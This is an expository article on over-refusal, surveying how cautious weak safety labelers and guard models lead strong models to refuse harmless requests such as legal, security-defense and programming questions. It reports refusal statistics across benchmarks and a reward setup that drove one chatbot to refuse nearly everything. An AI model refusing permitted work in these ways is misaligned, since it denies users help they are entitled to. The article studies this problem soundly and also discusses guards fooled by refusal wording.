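# Over-Refusal in Strong Models Trained on Cautious Weak Safety Labels

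## Background: weak labels, strong students and false refusals

Developers train AI chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Over-refusal is a model's tendency to also refuse harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a chatbot might respond with a warning about violence. Such mistakes may start in the training data. When hundreds of thousands of prompts must be labeled as harmful or harmless, a small model, a hurried person or an automatic classifier tends to label them.

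A weak labeler supplies the labels used to train a more capable model, the strong student. An over-cautious weak labeler marks harmless prompts as harmful, especially ones that mention weapons, drugs, religions or sexual identities. The student might copy this mistake, correct it because a capable model often understands a prompt better than its labeler did, or extend it to prompts that the labeler would have marked harmless. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training a strong student on the labels of a deliberately over-cautious labeler and counting the false refusals separately. The evidence comes from related experiments on weak supervision, noisy labels and how models learn to refuse. Conclusions about cautious safety labels are therefore inferences from those experiments, though some are fairly safe.

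### How safety labels enter training

In the simplest case the student is a classifier, trained until the probability of harm it gives each prompt is close to the label. It can then screen what users send to a chatbot or the text used to train another model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) screened training text by running a safety classifier over about 500 million documents. They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. For one version of their model, they removed the harmful documents from the training signal. For others, they inserted a short moral reflection into each harmful document and into an equally large sample of benign ones. A wrong score at this stage changes what the model learns from, long before it is trained to refuse.

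Labels can also reach the student through written replies. The developer pairs each prompt with a reply, and the student learns to reproduce it word by word. If a harm label decides which reply a prompt gets, a flagged prompt comes with a refusal and an unflagged one with an answer. The label itself is not kept in the data, so the only trace of a wrongly flagged prompt is a refusal paired with a harmless question. Safety prompts are usually a minority of this material. Minder and colleagues, for example, used 300,000 conversations, about a tenth of them on safety prompts. Replies can also fall between full refusal and full compliance. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a training set of 15,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. Each comes with a reply that separates the safe reading of the prompt from the unsafe one and answers the safe one in detail.

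Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot using preferences and rewards. Human raters compare or score the chatbot's replies, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers let an AI system supply part of the ratings. A rater who mistakes a harmless prompt for a dangerous one will prefer the refusal to the answer. The reward model may then score refusals above answers for similar prompts that no rater saw.

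Some prompts have no single correct harm label, because users with different intentions can ask for the same thing in the same words. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI addressed this by centring safety training on the reply, aiming for the most helpful response that stays within safety limits. Refusal then depends less on the prompt's harm label, though somebody still has to judge whether the reply is safe.

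### The weak-to-strong setup

The question of what a strong student learns from a weak labeler's errors goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, then at OpenAI, worried that humans would one day have to supervise models far more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that situation directly yet, so they used a small model in place of the human.

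1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task, then let it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak labeler, and its labels contain mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels instead. This is the ceiling, a measure of how well the large model could do with good supervision.

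The student's score normally falls between the other two. Burns and colleagues express its position as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

Each term is a score on the same test, such as accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its labeler, and 1 means it does as well as it would with all-correct labels.

The student might simply imitate the labels, errors included, because training rewards it for matching them. But a large pretrained model already has a good grasp of many tasks, and the labels may only need to show it which task to perform. On standard language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an added training term that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions. Results were much poorer when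 the task was to train a reward model for ChatGPT. This matters for over-refusal because training with rewards is one of the main ways chatbots learn to refuse.

These results may carry over only partly to cautious safety labels. The labeler in these experiments made mistakes because it was less capable, and its errors depended on the example rather than being random. The same can be true of a safety classifier that flags harmless prompts because they contain the word "kill". But an over-cautious labeler errs mostly in one direction. The 22 language datasets were also roughly balanced between two classes, whereas most prompts a chatbot receives are harmless.

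Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses of the analogy. First, their students had seen plenty of human-level work during pretraining, which may have made the right behaviour artificially easy to bring out. The same is probably true of over-refusal, since the web is full of programmers writing about killing processes, and a student can learn from them that the phrase is harmless. Second, their students may have had no ready concept of how a small model errs, which would have made the errors hard to imitate. The safety case looks worse here, because recent pretraining data contains many chatbot refusals. A student trained on them may already have a concept of an over-cautious chatbot, which would make an over-cautious labeler easier to imitate. Both extensions to refusals are inferences.

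### False refusals and missed harms

A labeler can be wrong about a prompt in two ways, and so can a chatbot.

| | Model refuses, or labeler flags | Model answers, or labeler passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt is harmful** | Correct refusal | Missed harm |
| **Prompt is benign** | False refusal | Correct answer |

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a benign prompt or labels it harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the model falsely refuses, and the miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that it neither refuses nor labels harmful. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses every prompt has a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%, and a model that answers every prompt has the reverse.

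Accuracy merges the two errors, and anyone who designs a score that combines them has to decide how bad each one is. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. The company justifies the weighting by the gravity of the harms it chose, which nearly everybody condemns. A developer could adopt the same weighting for good reasons and still ship a model that irritates nurses and criminal lawyers by refusing their harmless requests.

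Most false refusals occur on borderline benign prompts, meaning harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. Ordinary traffic contains few of these, so researchers have to write or generate them.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), some involve a harmless target or setting (how to build a weapon in Minecraft), and others ask about definitions, historical events or the private data of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts, included to identify models that answer anything. Most of these change a safe question as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

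Röttger and colleagues read every reply by hand and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal mixes the two, as when the model warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass it. Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6% when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. They attributed the failures to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They also pointed out that this Llama 2 model was ten times the size of the Mistral model they tested, and generally more capable, yet refused far more safe questions. The Mistral model complied with most of the unsafe ones.

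Hand-scoring does not scale, so the paper also tested two automated methods. Matching opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" doubled GPT-4's apparent refusal rate to 13.2%, partly because it counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal. Using GPT-4 as the judge missed most partial refusals. Both methods preserved the models' ranking but got the refusal rates wrong, which is a problem for checking whether a student refuses more than its labeler.

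*OR-Bench* is much larger and almost entirely machine-made. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a lightly restricted model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, from privacy to violence, and rewrite each into five that sound bad but are safe. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 benign prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected, and 600 harmful prompts as a check. The researchers detected refusals by keyword for the full set and used GPT-4 as the judge for the two smaller sets.

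This means OR-Bench is also built from model labels. The three-model vote was 93% accurate against expert judgments, and Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass it are harmful. They also tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter but dropped it because its verdicts were too conservative. If they had kept it, the benchmark would have mislabeled many borderline prompts as harmful. Claude 3 Opus is a clear example of an over-cautious labeler here, though nobody trained a student on its votes.

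Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Over-refusal did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On the hard subset, the smallest Llama 2 model refused 87.4% of safe prompts and the largest 96.0%, but in the next generation the rate fell with size, from 69.3% to 37.7%. The Llama 2 result needs some caution, because on the full set the largest model refused slightly less than the smaller ones, and the authors suspect the difference comes from how they chose the hard prompts. Even so, greater capability did not guarantee fewer false refusals.

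### Over-refusal in current models

False refusals have nearly disappeared on the older tests. Jordan (2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites to six commercial models in August. A reply counted as a refusal if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows selected results as percentages of prompts refused.

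| Model | XSTest (benign) | OR-Bench, hard subset (benign) | FalseReject (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models. The newer suites do, partly because their makers kept prompts that some model had already refused, so the refusal rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. Haiku 4.5 refuses the most prompts in both the hard benign suites and the harmful one, which fits the old trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. Size again predicts little, since Anthropic's small Haiku refuses far more benign prompts than its large Opus, while Google's light Flash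 model refuses fewer than the larger Pro.

These figures cover only refusals that the model wrote itself. Anthropic also runs a classifier in front of Opus 5, which blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and so accounted for nearly three quarters of the model's false refusals there. On HarmBench the classifier blocked another 34.6%, which is why Opus 5 looks more lenient in the table than it is in use. A labeler's mistakes can thus reach users without passing through a student. Jordan also found phrase matching as unreliable as before. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate over the whole collection at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, and it undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally.

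Over-refusal is worse outside the general-purpose suites. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology, reports that three frontier models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, a difference that the prompts' risk can't easily explain.

False refusals are also a problem in criminal law, where routine work involves violence, sex and crime. Courts and law firms often run small models on their own machines to keep case files confidential. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four such models on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In English, the models refused between 2.2% and 10.7% of the prompts. When the user first claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, the range became 2.6% to 21.8%. Three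 models refused significantly more often, while Qwen 3's refusal rate hardly changed. For two of the models, the polite introduction caused more refusals than a crude instruction to ignore all content restrictions.

The effect also appeared on real text when Kucherenko and colleagues asked models for the key information in 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments. Adding the court introduction raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none of the paragraphs. The effect also varied by language. On the OR-Bench prompts, the introduction raised the Swiss model Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. None of these differences depends on how dangerous the request is. The cause might be the safety data, its labels or something else in training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

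### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show what an over-cautious labeler does to a dataset. Of 10,000 prompts, 2,000 are harmful and 8,000 are benign, including 1,000 that are borderline. The labeler treats the prompts as follows.

| Prompts | Number | Flagged as harmful | Passed as benign | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Borderline benign | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
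| Other benign | 7,000 | 70 | 6,930 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,470 | 7,530 | 24.7% |

The labeler correctly classifies 1,800 harmful prompts and 7,330 benign ones, for an accuracy of 91.3%. It misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 670 of the 8,000 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 8.4% that most developers would probably tolerate in a cheap classifier. On borderline prompts, though, the false-positive rate is 60%. The measured rate would therefore be about 1% on a test of everyday questions and about 60% on a test like XSTest.

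If a developer then writes a refusal for every flagged prompt, 670 of the 2,470 refusals, more than a quarter, are responses to harmless questions. Nine in ten of these wrong refusals are for borderline prompts. The training data contains more refusals than answers for borderline prompts, so a student that learns the more common response will learn to refuse them.

PGR may not reflect this at all. Suppose a strong student catches all 2,000 harmful prompts and stops flagging the 70 ordinary benign ones, but still flags the same 600 borderline prompts. Its accuracy is 94.0%. If the ceiling model reaches 97%, the PGR is 2.7/5.7, or 0.47, close to what Burns and colleagues found on language tasks without the added confidence term. The student's false-positive rate on borderline prompts is still 60%.

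## What makes a safety labeler over-cautious

The labeler in the worked example flags 60% of borderline prompts, and several different causes could produce that rate. Its developer may have deliberately set a low threshold for flagging. The labeler may have learned to flag keywords such as "kill" regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. It may apply a stricter policy than the one the developer wants the student to follow. Or it may lack context, because it receives the prompt but no information about the person who sent it.

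Only the keyword shortcut is plainly an error. A low threshold and a strict policy are usually deliberate choices, and they cause problems when a student model learns from labels made for another purpose. When the prompt lacks context, a flag may be the best guess anyone could make.

Most of the evidence comes from guard models, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies for harm. They are usually small language models.

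### A low threshold

A guard typically estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful and flags the prompt if the estimate reaches a threshold. In an invented example, a guard gives 0.97 to "How do I make a pipe bomb?", 0.35 to "How do I make a bath bomb?" and 0.02 to "How do I make a cake?". It flags only the pipe bomb question at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the bath bomb question. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and adds the highest-scoring unflagged prompts first, so the extra false refusals fall mostly on borderline prompts.

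To test for this cause, a developer can raise the threshold and check whether the bath bomb prompt passes while the pipe bomb prompt stays flagged. This test requires the labeler's scores. If only the yes-or-no labels were saved, the student is trained on the same "harmful" label for both prompts.

Aegis, an open guard model, comes in a permissive and a defensive version. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) compared them on six test suites. On average, the permissive version missed 20.2% of harmful prompts and the defensive one missed 9.9%, but the share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful fell from 70.7% to 61.3%. The defensive version can still be a reasonable choice, because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

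A labeler can also end up with a low flagging threshold unintentionally. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a guard model's training data made it pass some borderline prompts that it had previously flagged. By the same logic, a guard model trained on too many harmful examples will probably flag too much.

### Keyword shortcuts

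A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Even ordinary words can be shortcuts. Tasawong and colleagues measured which words went with which label in the training data of WildGuard, another open guard. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can", because the safe examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands. A guard that learns this pattern can flag harmless commands. Their examples of wrongly flagged prompts include requests for a social media campaign that discusses obesity and for a scene from *Beauty and the Beast*.

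The researchers also gave the guards random strings of words associated with the harmful label. Although the strings contained no request, WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of them as the number of these words increased. Strings of random vocabulary did not have this effect.

Removing the shortcut can make a guard miss more harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues ran WildGuard on a shuffled copy of each prompt, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning, and subtracted part of that output from the guard's normal output. At full strength, the correction for harmful-sounding words raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the miss rate also rose from 6.4% to 13.7% because some of the guard's correct flags had depended on the same words as its false ones.

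A safety labeler can score well on XSTest while still relying on a shortcut such as keywords. WildGuard's flags were correct 98.4% of the time on XSTest, but only 39.9% of the time on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the XSTest result to the similar wording of XSTest's safe prompts and WildGuard's safe training examples. OR-Bench's benign prompts are also harder, so wording probably explains only part of the gap. Still, the similarity casts doubt on a claim in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). The paper presents its small guard's XSTest score, the best in its comparison, as evidence that the guard learned context instead of keywords, but that guard also learned from WildGuard's training data.

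Figurative language causes similar false flags. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) lists harmless prompts that a guard flagged because they contained "charge", "punish" or "burn it down". The guard also sometimes flagged prompts that opened with a common formula for bypassing safety rules but made a benign request.

A shortcut, such as relying on trigger words, makes a labeler rank prompts by harm in the wrong order, which a low threshold does not do. The labeler may score "Kill a Python process" higher than a politely worded request for help with poisoning someone, and then no threshold can pass the first and flag the second. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to reject malicious instructions missed 73–86% of attacks that avoided the usual trigger words and also rejected 25–71% of benign content.

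Changing a prompt's wording but not its intent, or its intent but not its wording, shows which of the two a labeler reacts to. A labeler that flags "kill a Python process" but passes "stop a Python process" is reacting to the verb. Some developers train on pairs that share wording but differ in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) matches each type of harmful prompt with benign prompts on the same topic, keeping the dangerous vocabulary where possible and changing only the purpose. The Qwen team's example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches a guard that "make" is harmless but leaves "bomb" as a perfect predictor of harm. "How to make a bath bomb" would have been a better match because it uses "bomb" in a harmless request.

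### A stricter policy

A labeler can apply its rules correctly and still be too cautious for the student. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the platform X permits consensual adult content if users label it properly, whereas some Reddit communities restrict it. A labeler built for one of those communities should flag a request for an explicit love scene between two adults. If a developer then uses its labels to train a writing assistant for adult fiction, the flag trains the assistant to refuse a request it should fulfill.

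Raising the threshold may not help here, because the disagreement is over whether explicit scenes are allowed. The labeler might assign a 99% probability that the scene is explicit, and it would be right.

Ding and colleagues built a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs, with human annotators sorting each item into one of five levels of severity. Under the strict policy only the lowest level counts as safe, under the moderate policy the lowest two, and under the loose policy the lowest three. They then tuned each guard's threshold separately for each policy. On prompts, Qwen3Guard still fell from an F1 of 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct; 100 is perfect.)

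Much of that fall may occur because F1 drops when harmful items are rarer. Half of the items count as harmful under the strict policy, but only a quarter do under the loose one. A guard that misclassifies 17% of harmful items and 17% of harmless ones would score 83 under the strict policy and about 71 under the loose one. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict policy, the same score a guard would get by flagging every item.

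Existing test suites give clearer evidence, because their makers followed different policies. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. It counts controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test set. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Strict mode therefore suits Aegis better but is over-cautious for OpenAI's test set. The report similarly notes that WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but is too conservative for OpenAI's.

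Policies also change over time. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation dataset of 50,000 notes in which a policy change alters 10,000 labels. A student trained on the old labels would be wrong about those notes even if every label had been correct when the labeler assigned it.

Whether a flag is an error therefore depends on the policy used to check it, and sometimes the reference labels are wrong. *GLiGuard* found that a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors came from ambiguous or doubtful reference labels. To test whether policy is the cause, a developer can have people relabel a sample of flagged prompts under the student's policy. If they allow the love scene but agree that it is explicit, the labeler read the scene correctly, and the label still has to change to fit the student's policy.

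### Missing context

"How does this persistence mechanism work?" is a question about how malicious software stays on a computer. Like OpenAI's firework question, it could come from a benign user, here someone cleaning an infected machine, or a malicious one writing malware. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders authorized to do the work.

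Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. Refusals were most common for system hardening (closing a system's weak points), at 43.8%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

The models seem to refuse prompts whose meaning is close to that of an attack, as a defender's questions usually are. Keywords explain little of this behavior. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals from the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorization, and did only slightly better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They reached 0.83 with a numerical representation of the whole prompt.

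Supplying the missing context increased refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the greater difficulty of those tasks can't explain the whole difference. The models refused 50.0% of prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorization. The court introduction that Kucherenko and colleagues added to legal prompts also increased refusals in most of their models. One possible reason is that people trying to trick a chatbot also claim to be authorized.

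These figures warrant some caution because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. They also tested chatbots answering users, so applying the figures to safety labelers is an inference.

When the labeler knows nothing about the sender, the right label for the persistence question depends on how many senders are attackers and how much the answer would help them. A cautious label may be a reasonable guess in that case. But it is an error for the labeler to ignore context it does have. It is also an error to train a student to refuse from the prompt alone if the student will later work inside a security company's own tool, where the system prompt identifies the user. A developer can separate these cases by adding true context to a flagged prompt and checking whether the flag disappears.

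### How far labelers differ: Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards as possible labelers on the same items. The benchmark, released in September, draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. The items cover harmful replies, borderline prompts, immoral acts, attempts to bypass safety rules, offensive dialogue and statements about social groups. About half of the items in each dataset are benign. The general-purpose models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), while the guards used their own output formats.

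| Labeler | Type | Benign items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8 | 34.5 |
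| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8 | 50.2 |

The guards' figures exclude the Ethics dataset because guards are not designed to judge immoral acts. On the six remaining datasets, the general models flagged 32.9% of benign items on average, more than any guard. The results for WildGuard and Aegis may be somewhat inflated because their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same name. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its rules cover only four types of harm.

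Llama is over-cautious even on prompts that are far from borderline. It flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents, a kind of mistake toxicity classifiers have made before. OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur. Students trained on the two models' labels would start with very different mistakes.

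Part of Llama's caution comes from the form of the question. When Hu swapped the two letters, so that A meant "do not flag", Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions but keeping the original letters lowered it from 97% to 49%. The letter swap raised OLMo's rate on the Ethics items from 3% to 73%. Varying the question is a good first check when using a general model as a labeler, since it takes little effort and false flags caused by the question's form have nothing to do with safety. A reasoning version of the same Llama model flagged 16.5% of benign items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones, so the base model's result doesn't show that 8 billion parameters are too few for the task.

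Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects different policies on what counts as unsafe. Hu had two stronger models relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. On the Aegis items, the models agreed closely with each other (0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less with the dataset's own labels (0.68 and 0.61). The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern if the Aegis annotators had applied a different policy from the models.

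### Confidence and temperature scaling

Looking for low-confidence labels is a poor way to find Llama's false flags. A model is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. Llama's calibration error was 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. Since it was right about only 15% of the benign items, it must have been nearly 90% confident on average when judging them. OLMo showed the opposite pattern, with a calibration error of 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Llama was least confident, its error rate on the rest was 33%, compared with 46% on all items.

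Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. Let z be the logarithm of the probability of "flag" divided by the probability of "do not flag". The method divides z by a constant T, which the developer fits on separate data, and turns the result back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The best T for Llama was about 9. For an item with z = 4, the correction lowers the probability of harm from 98% to 61%. Both are above 50%, so Llama flags the item either way. Dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign or the order of the items. Llama's calibration error fell to 0.12, but its false-positive rate stayed at 85%.

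To change the decisions, a developer has to move the threshold, for instance by requiring z to exceed 3 instead of 0. Scaling could still affect a student trained on the probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, because 61% is a much weaker signal to refuse than 98%.

### When refusal wording looks safe

Shortcuts can also make a labeler too lenient. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined guards that judge a chatbot's replies. WildGuard's training data contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In the training data of another guard family, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

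The gap comes from how developers build such data. They often collect safe replies from safety-trained chatbots, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training. As a result, almost no replies in the data contain both a refusal and harmful material, so the guard can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a refusal sentence changes a guard's verdict by adding one to harmful replies and leaving the rest unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful replies, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences without a refusal did so for only 0.7%. The rates with refusal sentences were 21.7% and 16.0% for the two GuardReasoner models, and about 5% for two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, whose makers had added more varied safe replies. That 5% was close to the two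 guards' control rates. These guards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference. Smaller versions of a guard were usually more affected than larger ones, which matters if developers choose small models as cheap labelers.

WildGuard flags harmless commands because the safe prompts in its training data were mostly questions. It also misses harmful replies because the refusals in its training data were all harmless. Raising its threshold to reduce false flags would make it miss more harmful replies.

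A labeler can cause over-refusal without wrongly flagging any safe response. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 when the safety labeler Qwen3Guard judged its output safe and 0 otherwise. The chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. If that rate covers the whole set, the chatbot refused at least 64% of the benign prompts. Qwen3Guard may have judged every reply correctly, since refusing is safe for any prompt, but the reward did not include helpfulness. When the team used a reward that also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%.

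## Inheriting, correcting and amplifying errors: how to tell them apart

The Qwen team's small chatbot learned to refuse nearly everything, possibly from labels that contained no mistakes. Another student might refuse only the harmless prompts that its labeler wrongly flagged. Better labels would help the second student but not the first, and an overall refusal rate doesn't show which problem a student has.

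### Three measurements on benign prompts

Suppose a developer has a set of benign prompts and knows what the labeler and the student each decided about every one. Three numbers describe how their errors relate.

- The inheritance rate is the student's false-positive rate on prompts that the labeler wrongly flagged. The student has corrected the rest.
- The new-error rate is the student's false-positive rate on prompts that the labeler rightly passed.
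- The amplification ratio is the student's overall false-positive rate divided by the labeler's. Above 1, the student refuses more benign prompts than its labeler flagged.

The table applies these figures to the labeler from the worked example, which wrongly flagged 670 of 8,000 benign prompts. Student A comes from that example, and Student B is also invented. Each makes 600 errors on the 10,000 prompts.

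| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed | 0 | 200 |
| False refusals shared with the labeler | 600 | 67 |
| New false refusals | 0 | 333 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| PGR | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Inheritance rate | 90% | 10% |
| New-error rate | 0% | 4.5% |
| Amplification ratio | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Student A has kept most of the labeler's caution, while Student B has dropped most of it but makes mistakes of its own. If all 333 of Student B's new false refusals are on everyday questions, along with 7 of the 67 it shares with the labeler, it refuses 4.9% of everyday questions, about five times the labeler's 1%. The overall ratio can therefore be below 1 even when a student amplifies errors on one kind of prompt, so it's worth calculating the ratio for each kind separately.

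The three figures are connected. If a is the labeler's false-positive rate, h the inheritance rate and n the new-error rate, then:

amplification ratio = h + n × (1 − a) / a

In the example, (1 − a)/a is about 11, because the labeler passed about eleven times as many benign prompts as it flagged. Each percentage point of new errors therefore adds 0.11 to the ratio. If Student A also refused 1% of the benign prompts the labeler passed, its ratio would rise from 0.90 to just over 1.

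Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, divided examples in the same way, by whether the weak label was right. Their labeler was a crude rule that called a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's numerical representation of each review. The rule was wrong about 11% of the negative reviews it labeled and 33% of the positive ones. The student was wrong about 4% and 35%, so it corrected errors on negative reviews and made slightly more on positive ones.

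We can estimate the inheritance and new-error rates from how often the student was wrong and how often it disagreed with the rule. On negative reviews, the student repeated about 14% of the rule's errors and got about 3% of the correctly labeled reviews wrong. On positive reviews, the figures were about 59% and 23%. These estimates are rough because each published number is the worst of five training runs, and the numbers may come from different runs.

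Lang and colleagues explain correction by the similarity between examples. If a mislabeled review has many correctly labeled paraphrases, and the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't copy the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong. Their measure of this overlap was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. From these values they calculated that the student's error would be at most 5% on negative reviews, well below the rule's 11%, and at most 37% on positive ones. The theory predicted correction only for negative reviews, which is where it occurred. In the safety case, a wrongly flagged question about killing a Python process may have correctly labeled paraphrases that use "stop" instead of "kill".

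More capable students may also inherit fewer errors. Burns and colleagues found that their strongest students copied the labeler's mistakes less than smaller students did, although their labelers were not over-cautious.

### Refusals from before the training

The student can make the same false refusal as the labeler without having inherited it. Prompts that fool the labeler are often hard, so a student trained on correct labels may get some of them wrong too. If the student was already a chatbot, it may also have learned to refuse them in earlier safety training. The inheritance rate therefore needs two baselines: the student before it was trained on the labeler's labels, and the same model trained on correct labels instead.

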